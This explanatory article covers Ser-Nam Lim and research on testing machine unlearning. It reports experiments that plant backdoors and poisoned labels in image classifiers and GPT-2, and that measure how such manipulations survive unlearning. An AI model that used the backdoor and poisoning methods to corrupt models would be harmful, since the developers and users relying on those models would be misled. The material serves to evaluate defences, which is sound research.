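# Ser-Nam Lim and the adversarial testing of machine unlearning

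## Who is Ser-Nam Lim, and what is machine unlearning?

Ser-Nam Lim is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Central Florida. His main field is computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. With five co-authors, he also wrote a 2022 paper on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. A company might want this because a customer has asked it to delete their data, or because some of the data turned out to be wrong. Retraining the model without that data would work, but for a large model this takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. The 2022 paper is about how to tell whether those methods work. Lim and his co-authors planted deliberate errors in the training data and then checked whether unlearning could remove their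 influence on the model.

### Lim's career

Lim received his doctorate from the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2005, according to his biography at the University of Central Florida (UCF). He spent ten years at General Electric's research laboratory, GE Research, first as a research scientist, then as manager of the computer vision lab and finally as a director. His work there included recognizing video content and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. He managed several AI teams at Meta from 2018 to 2023 and joined UCF in the fall of 2023.

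Readers familiar with the literature on AI risk could misread the word "safety" in Lim's biographies. At Meta, he led teams whose software interpreted the images and videos that people upload. The University of Central Florida gives the purpose as "platform safety", which meant detecting misinformation and other abuses of the platform. SimSearchNet, an image-matching system that Meta AI described during the COVID-19 pandemic, illustrates the scale of such work, though it is not a known product of Lim's teams. It checked every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day, against databases that people had compiled, including some of COVID-19 misinformation. The university also credits Lim with work on safety in the aviation and power industries, which concerns industrial equipment.

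Unlearning is a small part of Lim's published work. The University of Central Florida credits him with more than 150 peer-reviewed papers, and the ones it lists are mostly about computer vision, on topics such as storing a video inside a neural network, adapting a large image model to new tasks, and following events in a long film. His group there works on image and video generation and AI for augmented reality, among other topics, and Lim himself works on detecting manipulated media that could spread misinformation. Apart from the 2022 paper, he has no known public statements on unlearning, AI risk or regulation.

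### Who wrote the two papers

The 2022 paper is *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), which first went online in January 2022 and was revised in February 2022 and February 2023. Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu are equal first authors, followed by Amartya Sanyal, Lim, Philip Torr and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, in the order given in a 2023 citation on Goel's website. Readers can infer little about Lim's contribution from his position as fourth of six, because in machine learning the first authors have usually done most of the work and the last ones have usually supervised it, with no firm convention for the middle.

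Lim's five co-authors wrote a second paper without him, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), which addresses the case where a developer has found only part of the bad data. It reuses the test from the 2022 paper, so the two often come up together, but its conclusions are not Lim's.

Both papers acknowledge the same Meta grant to Prabhu. Lim was working at Meta when the first paper appeared, but the grant alone does not show that he arranged it or that Meta planned to use the results. Goel's funding for the 2024 paper came through ML Alignment Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI alignment research. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which considers unlearning as a way to suppress dangerous knowledge, has nineteen authors, including three of the five: Prabhu, Sanyal and Torr. Lim is not among them either.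 His other listed work with Torr is a 2023 computer vision paper on labelling the parts of an image.

### What unlearning is for

The oldest motive for machine unlearning is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a limited right to have organizations erase their personal data. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note that strict interpretations of this right extend it to products made from the data, such as trained models. Under that reading, a company that deletes a customer's photographs but keeps a model trained on them has only partly complied. Lawyers and regulators are still working out what this means. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, brought data protection regulators and technical experts together to discuss unlearning in large language models. Jevan Hutson, who co-wrote a law review article on unlearning and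 privacy, discussed the subject on a podcast of the University of Washington School of Law.

The other motive for unlearning is bad data. Developers collect training data from millions of web pages and often pay outside contractors to label it, so they cannot check all of it. Some of it may contain honest mistakes, such as labels from annotators who misread the instructions for telling two categories apart, and some may have been sabotaged. A developer who discovers either problem after training may prefer to repair the model while it stays in service.

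These two aims affect accuracy differently. A customer's private photographs are usually good training data, so a model tends to get slightly worse without them, whereas removing wrong data should improve it, at least on the kind of input that the wrong data affected. Goel and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a developer removing bad data also does not need to prove that every trace of it has gone. A mislabelled picture of a cat, for example, poses no privacy risk. A method can therefore suit one aim and fail the other, and a developer may learn very little from a privacy evaluation about whether a repair has worked.

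### Why a model is not a database

Deleting a customer from a database is simple because the customer's record is stored in a known place and the other records do not depend on it. A trained neural network has no such records. It consists of many numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a small batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times and usually goes through the whole dataset more than once.

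One photograph therefore makes a tiny change to a great many weights, on top of the changes from all the others. Logging those changes and subtracting them afterwards would not help much. The size and direction of each change depend on the weights' values at that moment, so a photograph used early in training affects all the later changes, including those produced by other people's photographs.

How widely the data's influence spreads seems to depend on what the model learned from it. Goel and colleagues compared how much each weight mattered to the data they wanted to remove and to the rest. When the bad data had planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger pattern that makes a model give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker), a few weights stood out sharply. When the bad data had mixed up two categories, no weights stood out that way. This fits the idea that ordinary confusions are spread thinly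 across the network, although the comparison covers only two kinds of manipulation in image classifiers.

### Exact and inexact unlearning

The deletion set, which many papers call the "forget set", contains the training examples whose influence researchers want to remove. The remaining examples are the retain set. Exact unlearning means retraining the model, in whole or in part, so that no part of the result was trained on the deletion set. For example, if a user asks the company behind a photo-sorting app to delete her photographs, the company can discard its model and train a new one on everyone else's photographs.

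One way to reduce the computation needed for retraining, proposed by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021, is to split the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. With ten equal parts, a request to delete one photograph means retraining only one of the ten models. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Fifty photographs scattered at random will very probably include at least one from every part, and then the company has to retrain all ten models.

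Inexact unlearning updates the trained model using less computation than exact unlearning, and aims to come close to the same result. The photo company might keep its model and train it a little longer on everyone else's pictures, hoping that the traces of the deleted ones fade. Other methods change the model's outputs on the deletion set, or shrink the weights that seem to matter most to those outputs. For some simple kinds of model, mathematicians have proved limits on how far the result can be from that of exact unlearning. Deep neural networks mostly lack such guarantees, so developers have to test the result.

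The benchmark in these tests is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Let S be the full training data, F the deletion set and A the training procedure. The original model is then A(S), and the retrained model is A(S − F). An unlearning method U turns the original model into a new one, U(A(S), S, F). It succeeds to the extent that the new model is indistinguishable from A(S − F).

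Retraining a model twice on the same data produces different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Evaluators therefore have to compare the range of models that unlearning tends to produce with the range that retraining tends to produce. In practice, they look mainly at how the models behave. Testing an unlearning method this way also requires the retraining that the method is meant to avoid, so the tests mostly use models small enough to train many times.

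A model can unlearn a photograph and still classify it correctly, so failure to classify it isn't evidence of unlearning. A model trained without a user's picture of a beach will usually still recognize the beach, because it was trained on plenty of other beach pictures. Some unlearning methods push a model towards random guessing on the deletion set, which makes it less like the retrained model.

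*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (2026) describes a related problem with removing whole categories. If a developer removes every picture of a cat from the training data and retrains, the new model will probably classify a cat as something similar, such as a dog. A method that only suppresses the answer "cat" may not produce the same pattern. The paper introduces an attack that uses predictions on related categories to detect signs that the supposedly removed one still influences the model, and many recent methods are vulnerable to it.

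### Memorization and property generalization

Training data has at least two effects on a model, and the 2022 paper depends on distinguishing them. One is memorization, which is what a model stores about particular training examples. The photo app might label one user's picture of her kitchen with near certainty, but label pictures of similar kitchens it has never processed with noticeably less confidence. Researchers measure memorization on the deletion set.

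Property generalization occurs when a model applies a pattern it learned from the deletion set to examples it has not seen. Suppose a wildlife club uploads several thousand photographs with every fox tagged as a dog. The app may then tag a fox as a dog in a new photograph from someone outside the club. To find this effect, an evaluator has to test the model on photographs outside the training data.

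Privacy research has mostly focused on memorization. Its usual test is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. This is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. After successful unlearning, an attacker should do no better on the deleted photograph than they would against the retrained model. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes and four co-authors (2024) warned that poor evaluations give a false sense of privacy. Deleted examples differ in how they respond to unlearning, and simple attempts to adjust when unlearning stops for each one did not solve the problem.

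Membership inference is largely irrelevant to the wildlife club's problem with foxes. The app could still label foxes as dogs even if no one could detect that it had been trained on the club's photographs. It could also learn to label foxes correctly while an outsider could still work out which photographs it was trained on.

The usual choice of deletion set makes the first of these failures hard to notice. In *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, Wichert and Sikdar describe the standard procedure, in which evaluators pick the deletion set at random from the training data. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that researchers often use for this, has 50,000 training images in ten equal categories, one of which is dogs. A random deletion set of 500 images contains about 50 dogs and leaves about 4,950. A model retrained on the remaining images will recognize new dogs about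 as well as the original did. Since the original model already performs much like the retrained one on unseen pictures, a method that does nothing would score well.

Researchers can use a deletion set to test unlearning only if the model learned something from it that it could not have learned from the retain set. Goel and colleagues, including Lim, ensured this by swapping labels between two categories before training. They called this procedure the interclass confusion test.

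## How did the 2022 paper test unlearning, and what did it find?

A model trained on cats labelled as dogs and dogs labelled as cats will confuse the two far more often than it otherwise would. An unlearning method that works should return the confusion to its normal level. Goel and colleagues based their test on this idea, after setting out criteria for a good evaluation and arguing that no existing one met them all. Lim's name first appears on the February 2023 revision of the paper, which also proposes two simple unlearning methods as baselines.

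### Why earlier tests fall short

One older test measures the distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of the retrained model. Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper shows that two linear networks with nearly the same weights may not behave in nearly the same way. In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results.

Suppose two such networks, each with four layers, distinguish cats from dogs using two numbers. The first number, x, describes the shape of the animal's ears. The second, y, describes the brightness of one corner of the picture, which has nothing to do with the animal. In the first layer, network 1 gives y a weight of 0 and network 2 gives it a weight of 0.01. All their other weights are identical. The three later layers each multiply the corner number by 10, so together they multiply it by 1,000, and they leave the ear number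 as it was. The final outputs are:

- network 1: x
- network 2: x + 10y

A positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". For a picture with x = 1 and y = 0, both networks output 1 and answer "cat". If the corner darkens slightly, so that y = −0.2, network 1 still outputs 1, but network 2 outputs −1 and answers "dog". Network 2 is fragile, although only one of its weights differs from network 1's, and only by 0.01. (The printed statement of the theorem swaps the two networks. The proof in the appendix has them the right way round.)

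Suppose the model had learned to use the corner brightness from the deletion set. The retrained model would be network 1, and an unlearning method that produced network 2 would look almost perfect by weight distance even though network 2 still used the corner brightness. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and real networks are not linear. But it does show that a small weight distance doesn't guarantee success. A large distance doesn't prove failure either, since retraining twice on the same data gives different weights.

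Evaluators can compare the models' outputs instead, but choosing the inputs is difficult. If y is 0 in every test picture, networks 1 and 2 give identical answers. An average over many ordinary pictures can also hide a problem, because for some unlearning methods the outputs differ more from the retrained model's as the test examples become more similar to the deleted ones.

A third approach is to train the unlearned model on the deletion set again and time how long it takes to recover its old performance. Quick recovery suggests that some of the information was still there. However, a model may also recover quickly because it learned most of what it needs from the retain set, or slowly because unlearning damaged it. Recovery time also depends on the training settings, such as the size of each update.

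Membership inference measures only memorization, even in its later, stronger versions, so it can miss errors like the wildlife club's mislabelled foxes.

### The interclass confusion test

Goel and colleagues describe their test as "black-box", which means that the evaluator needs only the model's answers and never has to inspect its weights. With cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and 4,000 mislabelled images, the procedure could run as follows:

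1. The evaluator takes 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs from the training data and swaps their labels. These 4,000 images are the deletion set. The other 46,000 keep their correct labels and form the retain set.
2. The evaluator trains a model on all 50,000 images. This is the original model, and it has learned to confuse cats with dogs.
3. The evaluator applies an unlearning method to the original model, specifying all 4,000 images to remove.
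4. The evaluator trains another model from scratch on the retain set, as the reference.
5. The evaluator counts how often each of the three models mistakes a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat.

The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to the first step, in which the tester, rather than an outside attacker, manipulates the training data to make unlearning hard. An engineer might similarly introduce a fault to check whether an alarm detects it.

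Unlike with a random deletion set, the original and retrained models should now differ clearly on new images, so a method that does nothing will fail. Swapping labels between only two categories also gives the evaluator a specific error to look for. If the evaluator had scattered wrong labels across all ten categories, the model could still have memorized them, but it would have had no consistent pattern to apply to new images.

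The score is the targeted error, the share of examples from the two categories that the model assigns to the other of the two:

targeted error = (cats labelled "dog" + dogs labelled "cat") / (all cats and dogs tested)

The evaluator judges the answers against the true labels, even for the images whose labels were swapped. The targeted error shows memorization of the false labels when measured on the deletion set, and property generalization when measured on new images of cats and dogs.

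The reference value is above zero because cats and dogs look alike in 32-by-32-pixel images, so even a model trained only on correct labels will mix up some of them. A lower targeted error isn't always better, either. If an unlearning method made the model label every cat and dog as a frog, the targeted error would be zero, but the model would be useless for those animals. Evaluators therefore have to report ordinary test error as well.

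Passing the test is necessary for successful unlearning but doesn't prove it. The retain set in this example still contains 3,000 correctly labelled cats and 3,000 correctly labelled dogs. Further training on those pictures may correct the model's answers by teaching it the right labels again, and some trace of the deleted images could survive in a form that doesn't affect the choice between cat and dog. That might be enough to repair the model, but not to protect privacy.

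### Two simple methods

The first of the two methods Goel and colleagues proposed is EU-k, short for "exact unlearning" of the last k layers. The developer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, resets the last k layers to random weights, and trains those layers from scratch on the retain set. The name is a little misleading, because the earlier layers were trained on the deletion set. EU-k is exact only if k covers the whole network, which makes it the same as full retraining.

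CF-k also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, but it continues training the last k layers on the retain set without resetting them first. The initials stand for "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they are trained further on other data. CF-k uses this tendency for unlearning, though it is usually a problem, for instance when a developer wants to teach a model a new task without making it worse at an old one.

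In both methods, a small k means the training program updates fewer weights and can skip much of the calculation for the earlier layers, but whatever those layers learned from the bad data stays in the model. A larger k lets unlearning change more of the network but takes more computation. For the same k, CF-k can often stop sooner than EU-k because its layers start from weights that already work.

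Neither method needs elaborate mathematics, so both are useful as baselines. A more complicated method that can't beat one of them is hard to justify. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a comparison of 18 unlearning methods, includes both EU-k and CF-k.

### The comparison with earlier methods

Goel and colleagues tested the baselines against four earlier methods on a five-category subset of CIFAR. They compared how much each method forgot, how many errors the resulting model made on test images, and how long unlearning took. EU-k and CF-k outperformed several popular methods.

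Two of the methods in the comparison change the weights directly, with little or no further training. The Fisher method, which Golatkar (2020) tested on small image classifiers, adds random noise to the weights to hide information about the deletion set. The noise has to be strong enough to do this without ruining the model's performance on the retain set, so the method estimates how sensitive that performance is to each weight and adds less noise where the sensitivity is high.

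The NTK-Fisher method estimates what the weights would have been without the deletion set, and moves them there in one step. NTK stands for "neural tangent kernel", which approximates how a network's outputs change during training. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) assumed that the developer had made the model by fine-tuning a general pretrained one. Fine-tuning usually keeps the weights close to their starting point, so the approximation is more likely to be accurate.

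The choice of a five-category subset probably has to do with how much computation this calculation takes. *Fast-NTK* (Li, 2024) gives 8 million weights and 500 images as an example of the scale to which NTK-based methods are often limited. A straightforward version needs one number for every combination of weight, image and category, which at that scale comes to 20 billion numbers for five categories. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 100 times as many images and twice as many categories.

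The comparison is good evidence that sophisticated methods could do worse than very simple ones on a problem small enough for every method to be run, but it can't show how the methods would rank on a large model, where some would be impractical anyway.

### How much confusion the methods removed

Larger experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) show the effects of CF-k more clearly. Goel and colleagues mislabelled 4,000 images in CIFAR-10 and 400 in CIFAR-100, in each case 40 per cent of the training images in the two chosen categories. The table shows how many mislabelled images each model still confused. CF-10 and CF-50 are CF-k with k set to 10 and 50.

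| Model | CIFAR-10: confused, of 4,000 | Excess removed | CIFAR-100: confused, of 400 | Excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 0% | 395 | 0% |
| After CF-10 | 1,226 | 68% | 325 | 21% |
| After CF-50 | 569 | 93% | 86 | 93% |
| Retrained | 390 | 100% | 64 | 100% |

The "excess" is the confusion that the false labels caused beyond what the retrained model shows. On CIFAR-10 it is 3,016 − 390 = 2,626 images. CF-10 reduced the number of confused images by 1,790 (68 per cent of the excess), and CF-50 by 2,447 (93 per cent).

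On CIFAR-100, CF-10 achieved much less. The original model had learned the false labels almost perfectly, confusing 395 of the 400 images, and CF-10 corrected only 70 of them. CF-50 again removed 93 per cent of the excess. A developer who had tried CF-10 only on CIFAR-10 might have concluded that it worked fairly well for little computation, and would have badly overestimated how well it worked on CIFAR-100.

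Overall test error on CIFAR-100 barely changed, even though the confusion fell sharply. This is partly because the two affected categories make up only 2 per cent of the test images, so misclassifying all of them would add at most two percentage points to the overall error rate. A developer who watched only the overall figure could easily miss both the original fault and the failure to repair it.

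These results are also evidence against methods that change only the last layer of a network, which are attractive because that layer is small and its mathematics is relatively simple. If the earlier layers have learned to represent cats and dogs in nearly the same way, the last layer has little information for telling them apart. CF-10 updated more than the last layer and still left 79 per cent of the excess confusion on CIFAR-100. The evaluator can detect the remaining confusion from the model's answers alone, without knowing which layers cause it.

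How well an unlearning method appears to work may also depend on how the developer trained the original model. Regularization techniques, such as weight decay and data augmentation, discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, while data augmentation randomly crops or flips the pictures so that the model rarely receives exactly the same one twice. Both tend to make individual false labels harder to memorize, which can leave less for unlearning to remove. Golatkar, for example, used weight decay but no data augmentation. A fair comparison of unlearning methods therefore has to start from models trained in the same way.

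It is hard to say whether 93 per cent is enough. After CF-50, the CIFAR-10 model still confused 179 more of the mislabelled images than the retrained model did. Researchers have no agreed pass mark for the test, and the right one probably depends on the use, since a few extra mistakes matter less in a photo album than in a medical scanner. The variation between several retrained models would be a reasonable yardstick. The evaluator should also repeat the original training with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), because some unlearning methods are so sensitive to the seed that results from a single original model can be unrepresentative.

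A company can't run the test on a model it has already trained, because the errors have to be in the data from the start. It would have to train a second model on data with planted errors, apply its unlearning method to that model, and assume the method works similarly on the first. This takes little compute for small image classifiers like those in the 2022 paper, but for a model that took months to train, the company would probably have to use a much smaller stand-in. The test also gives the unlearning method a complete list of the mislabelled images, while in practice developers may have found only some of them. The 2024 paper addresses that case.

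## What happens when only some of the bad data is found?

A realistic audit of 50,000 training images examines only a random sample. If the sample is a tenth of the data, it will contain roughly a tenth of the bad images, and the developer has to repair the model while the rest remain undetected. Lim's five co-authors, working without him, named this problem corrective unlearning. Their 2024 paper shows that most existing methods fail at it, including full retraining.

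### Why retraining stops being the reference

The manipulated set, M, contains all the training examples that someone has tampered with or mislabelled. The deletion set, F, now contains only the ones that the developer has found. The identified fraction is the size of F divided by the size of M:

α = |F| / |M|

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with, or "poisoning", 500 images, and the developer finds 400 of them, so the fraction found is α = 0.8. If the developer deletes those 400 and retrains from scratch, the new model still learns from the other 100. Those may be enough to plant the backdoor again, since Goel and colleagues got similar results when they poisoned only 100 CIFAR-10 images.

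In the earlier notation, retraining produces A(S − F), but the developer wants A(S − M), a model trained on none of the manipulated data. The two are the same only when α = 1. Otherwise A(S − M) is the better reference, but only a tester who planted the bad data can train that model.

Goel and colleagues measure success with two numbers. Both depend on the affected domain, D, which is the kind of input on which the bad data causes mistakes. For a backdoor, D is every image that contains the trigger. For swapped cat and dog labels, it is every image of a cat or dog.

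- corrected accuracy = P(the model's answer is right | the input is in D)
- retained accuracy = P(the model's answer is right | the input is not in D)

Unlearning should raise corrected accuracy without lowering retained accuracy. The paper suggests comparing methods by the smallest α at which corrected accuracy reaches a set share of the reference model's, such as 90 per cent. At that share, if the reference model classified 90 per cent of the triggered images correctly, a method would have to classify 81 per cent correctly.

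Retraining works if the developer has a complete list of the bad data, and the only objection to it is the amount of computation it requires. But it can fail with a partial list, no matter how much computation the developer uses. Using the bad examples already found to recognize the others can be very hard. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the developer has at most 500 poisoned examples, each consisting of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker will usually try to make the trigger inconspicuous. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory which suggest that the task may be impossible under such conditions.

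### How five methods performed

Goel and colleagues tested two manipulations, a backdoor and interclass confusion. For the backdoor, they altered 1 per cent of the training images, turning 0.3 per cent of each image's pixels white in the bottom right corner (about three pixels in a CIFAR image) and changing the label to the first category. For interclass confusion, they swapped half the labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They also tried the backdoor on PCam, a set of lymph node scans used to train models to detect whether cancer has spread to the tissue. They varied α from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

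Two of the five methods were retraining from scratch and CF, which here means training every layer further on the retain set. Bad Teacher trains the model to match the outputs of a randomly initialized network on the deletion set and those of the original model on everything else. Scrub alternates between training the model away from its old answers on the deletion set and training it on the retain set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most to the deletion set, without any training.

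| Method | Backdoor | Interclass confusion | Change in retained accuracy, CIFAR-10 backdoor (points) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No improvement below α = 0.8 | Improves steadily with α | +0.75 | 49.9 |
| CF | Poor | Better than Scrub | +0.97 | 10.5 |
| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.29 | 33.2 |
| Scrub | Poor, but better than CF | Worse than CF | +0.69 | 16.9 |
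| SSD | Works from α = 0.1 | No improvement | −8.94 | 1.8 |

Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until the developer knew about more than roughly 80 per cent of the poisoned images. SSD removed it when the developer knew about only 10 per cent, or 50 images, and was by far the fastest method. However, it lowered retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 90.5 to 81.6 per cent, which most developers would find unacceptable. On CIFAR-100 it fell by 3.25 points.

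SSD was also very sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each data point and kept the one with the best score, giving equal weight to accuracy on ordinary validation images and the share of the deletion set on which the model had changed its answer. A developer could do the same, since neither measure requires knowing the bad images that haven't been found, but the results depend on a thorough search.

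The smaller interclass confusion experiments show why memorization and property generalization should be checked separately. With only 100 swapped labels in CIFAR-100, the models classified new maples and oaks about as well as before, but even after unlearning they still misclassified the mislabelled training images.

### Why SSD removes a backdoor but not a confusion

SSD estimates how important each weight is to a set of examples from how strongly the error on those examples responds to a change in the weight. It then divides the weight's importance to the deletion set by its importance to the rest of the training data. If the ratio r is above a chosen threshold, the weight shrinks:

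new weight = old weight × min(λ / r, 1)

λ controls the strength of the dampening. With λ = 1, a weight with a ratio of 800 shrinks to 1/800 of its old value.

Because SSD involves no further training, the model can't relearn the trigger from the poisoned images that remain. Those images affect the importance estimates only slightly, because they are averaged with far more clean images. At α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, there are 450 undetected poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones.

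The method needs the damage to sit in a few weights, and the earlier comparison of weights suggests that this is true of a backdoor but not of a confusion. In the model with the backdoor, some weights had ratios of around 800, while in the model that confused two categories, no ratio reached 200. Linking one white patch to one category may take only a few weights, which SSD can find from a small sample. The ratios fit this explanation well but don't prove it, because nobody varied how concentrated the damage was while keeping everything else the same.

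Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, generalize the point by ranking manipulations according to their regularity, or how much the bad examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, interclass confusion has more, and a backdoor has the most. Regularity also explains why retraining fails so abruptly on the backdoor. A few leftover poisoned images are enough to teach the model the trigger, which then affects its answer for every image that contains the trigger. A leftover image with a random wrong label mostly damages the model's answer for that one image.

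Scrub did well on PCam even when the developer had found relatively few of the poisoned scans, because PCam has only two labels. Scrub pushes the model away from the wrong label, and if "no cancer" is wrong, the answer must be "cancer". In CIFAR-10, ruling out one category leaves nine, so the PCam result is little evidence of how well Scrub would work on tasks with more than two categories.

### What the experiment left out

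Goel and colleagues tested only two simple manipulations, because existing methods already failed on them. They didn't test against an adaptive attacker, who knows which unlearning method the developer will use and designs the bad data to survive it. For example, an attacker who expected SSD might look for a trigger that the model has to store across many weights.

They also assumed that the deletion set was a uniform random sample of the manipulated set. This is reasonable if the developer audits a random part of the data, but less so if an automatic filter finds the most obvious cases. And they assumed that every image in the deletion set was bad, whereas real detection methods also flag clean images, sometimes far more of them than bad ones.

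### Methods that work from a partial list

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, who also developed SSD, reduced its side effects within months in *Potion* (2024). They changed the importance estimate so that extreme values are rarer, and added a search that increases the dampening until the trigger stops working on the known poisoned images. Averaged over experiments in which the developer knew anything from one poisoned image to all of them, the new method removed 93.7 per cent of the poison, against 83.4 per cent for SSD and 40.7 per cent for retraining. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.68 points to 1.41. This makes SSD's approach much more practical for backdoors, but *REM* found that Potion fails badly on less regular manipulations, as one would expect if it still relies on the damage being concentrated.

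REM adds new neurons to the network, steers the influence of the remaining bad data into them during further training, and then switches them off. It was the only method in the comparison to perform well at all three levels of regularity and with anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of the bad data identified. The tests used small image datasets. None of Lim's co-authors worked on REM or Potion.

Goel and Kumaraguru helped extend corrective unlearning to graph neural networks, which learn from linked items such as papers that cite one another. These models combine each item's features with those of its neighbours, so one bad item can affect many others. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (2024, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025), Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues found that existing graph unlearning methods failed even when given every bad item. Their method, Cognac,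 identifies the neighbours that the known bad items affect most and moves the model's representations of those neighbours away from its representations of the bad items. It alternates this with training steps that undo what the model learned from the wrong labels.

Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy when only 5 per cent of the manipulated data had been identified, and it was about eight times as efficient as retraining. In one comparison on a network of computer scientists, it raised accuracy on the affected categories from 44.3 to 79.3 per cent, while a model trained on fully corrected data reached 90.1. Accuracy on the other categories fell from 89.8 to 82.3 per cent in that comparison, although the loss on this dataset was 1.4 points or less when averaged over the different fractions of manipulated data identified. The method relies on linked items usually belonging to the same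 category, so it can't be applied directly to ordinary image classifiers.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, which also works when only 10 per cent of the bad data is identified. RELOAD resets selected weights and then trains the model on the retain set. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 poisoned images, it kept corrected accuracy high at every identified fraction. This is surprising, because when only 10 of the images are identified, the last step trains on the other 90, which ought to bring the backdoor back. Bad Teacher beat RELOAD on the CIFAR-100 backdoor, though it needed much more computation. It had done poorly in the 2024 paper, so the ranking of methods evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

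Some developers no longer have the training data at all. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, make a small set of new bad examples of the suspected type and briefly train the damaged model on them, which makes the fault worse. They then move the weights in the opposite direction:

corrected weights = damaged weights − c × (worsened weights − damaged weights)

For a backdoor, they choose the smallest c that cuts the trigger's success rate to 1 per cent or less. In their tests, the method nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. But the developer has to know what kind of manipulation to imitate, whereas Goel and colleagues assumed that the developer doesn't know this.

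Unlearning without the retain set is attractive when that set may be contaminated, but it has theoretical limits. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. In one case, a model sorts numbers by a cut-off and stores only the training example at the boundary. Deleting that example requires the next one along, which the model has not kept. To handle every possible deletion request, such a model may have to store as much information as the entire dataset. The result concerns how closely unlearning can match retraining, so it doesn't rule out a rougher repair like the one SSD attempts.

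### Tracing the bad data from a mistake

Prabhu and Sanyal worked on the detection problem with Li, Li and colleagues in *Delta-Influence* (2024). Their method starts from a single test image that the poisoned model misclassifies, and uses an influence function to estimate how much each training example contributed to the error. It then gives the image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and recalculates the estimates, with many variations. The influence of poisoned examples drops almost every time, while that of clean examples shows no consistent pattern, so the method flags the examples whose influence drops most reliably.

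The group tested three attacks on both CIFAR datasets. When the model was retrained without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in all six cases. The next best detection methods achieved this in three. However, the method also produced many false positives. For the white-patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1 per cent of the 500 poisoned images, but only 17.6 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned, so roughly 2,300 clean images were discarded. Retraining and CF still worked well despite this loss, but SSD and Scrub lost much more accuracy when the deletion set contained clean images.

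One result complicates the use of α. Witches' Brew is an attack that adds faint patterns to training images without changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 19.4 per cent of the poisoned images, about 97 of the 500, yet removing the images it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Removing the other 403 or so poisoned images left the success rate at 100 per cent. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the flagged set also contained some 2,800 clean images. Even so, it suggests that finding the right fifth of the bad data can work better than finding the other four fifths. By contrast, when the poison was an invisible pattern spread over the whole image, the developer had to find nearly all of the poisoned examples.

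### Failure with the complete list

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using several kinds of attack, and no method removed them all. None of Lim's co-authors was involved in the study.

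Both baselines from the 2022 paper did badly against an attack designed to lower overall accuracy. With 750 poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 model was 81.7 per cent accurate before unlearning. CF-k reduced this to 71.2 per cent and EU-k to 49.9. Further training of the whole network raised accuracy from 81.7 to 87.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 from retraining. EU-k was still improving when it reached the compute limit, so a higher limit might have helped.

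Further training of the whole network (CF) failed against Witches' Brew, whereas Li and colleagues found that it worked about as well as retraining. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues followed the 2024 paper's training protocol, which on CIFAR-10 allows CF a quarter of the original training steps.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also seem to move the weights in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. If so, training on more clean data would not reverse the change. The evidence for both explanations comes from simple linear models, and it's unclear how well it applies to deep networks.

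The same experiments support the earlier warning about membership inference. The group added random noise to some training images, then checked the model for traces of that noise after unlearning. Every method tested on the image classifier left traces, although most had passed a standard membership inference test.

### Incomplete lists in language models

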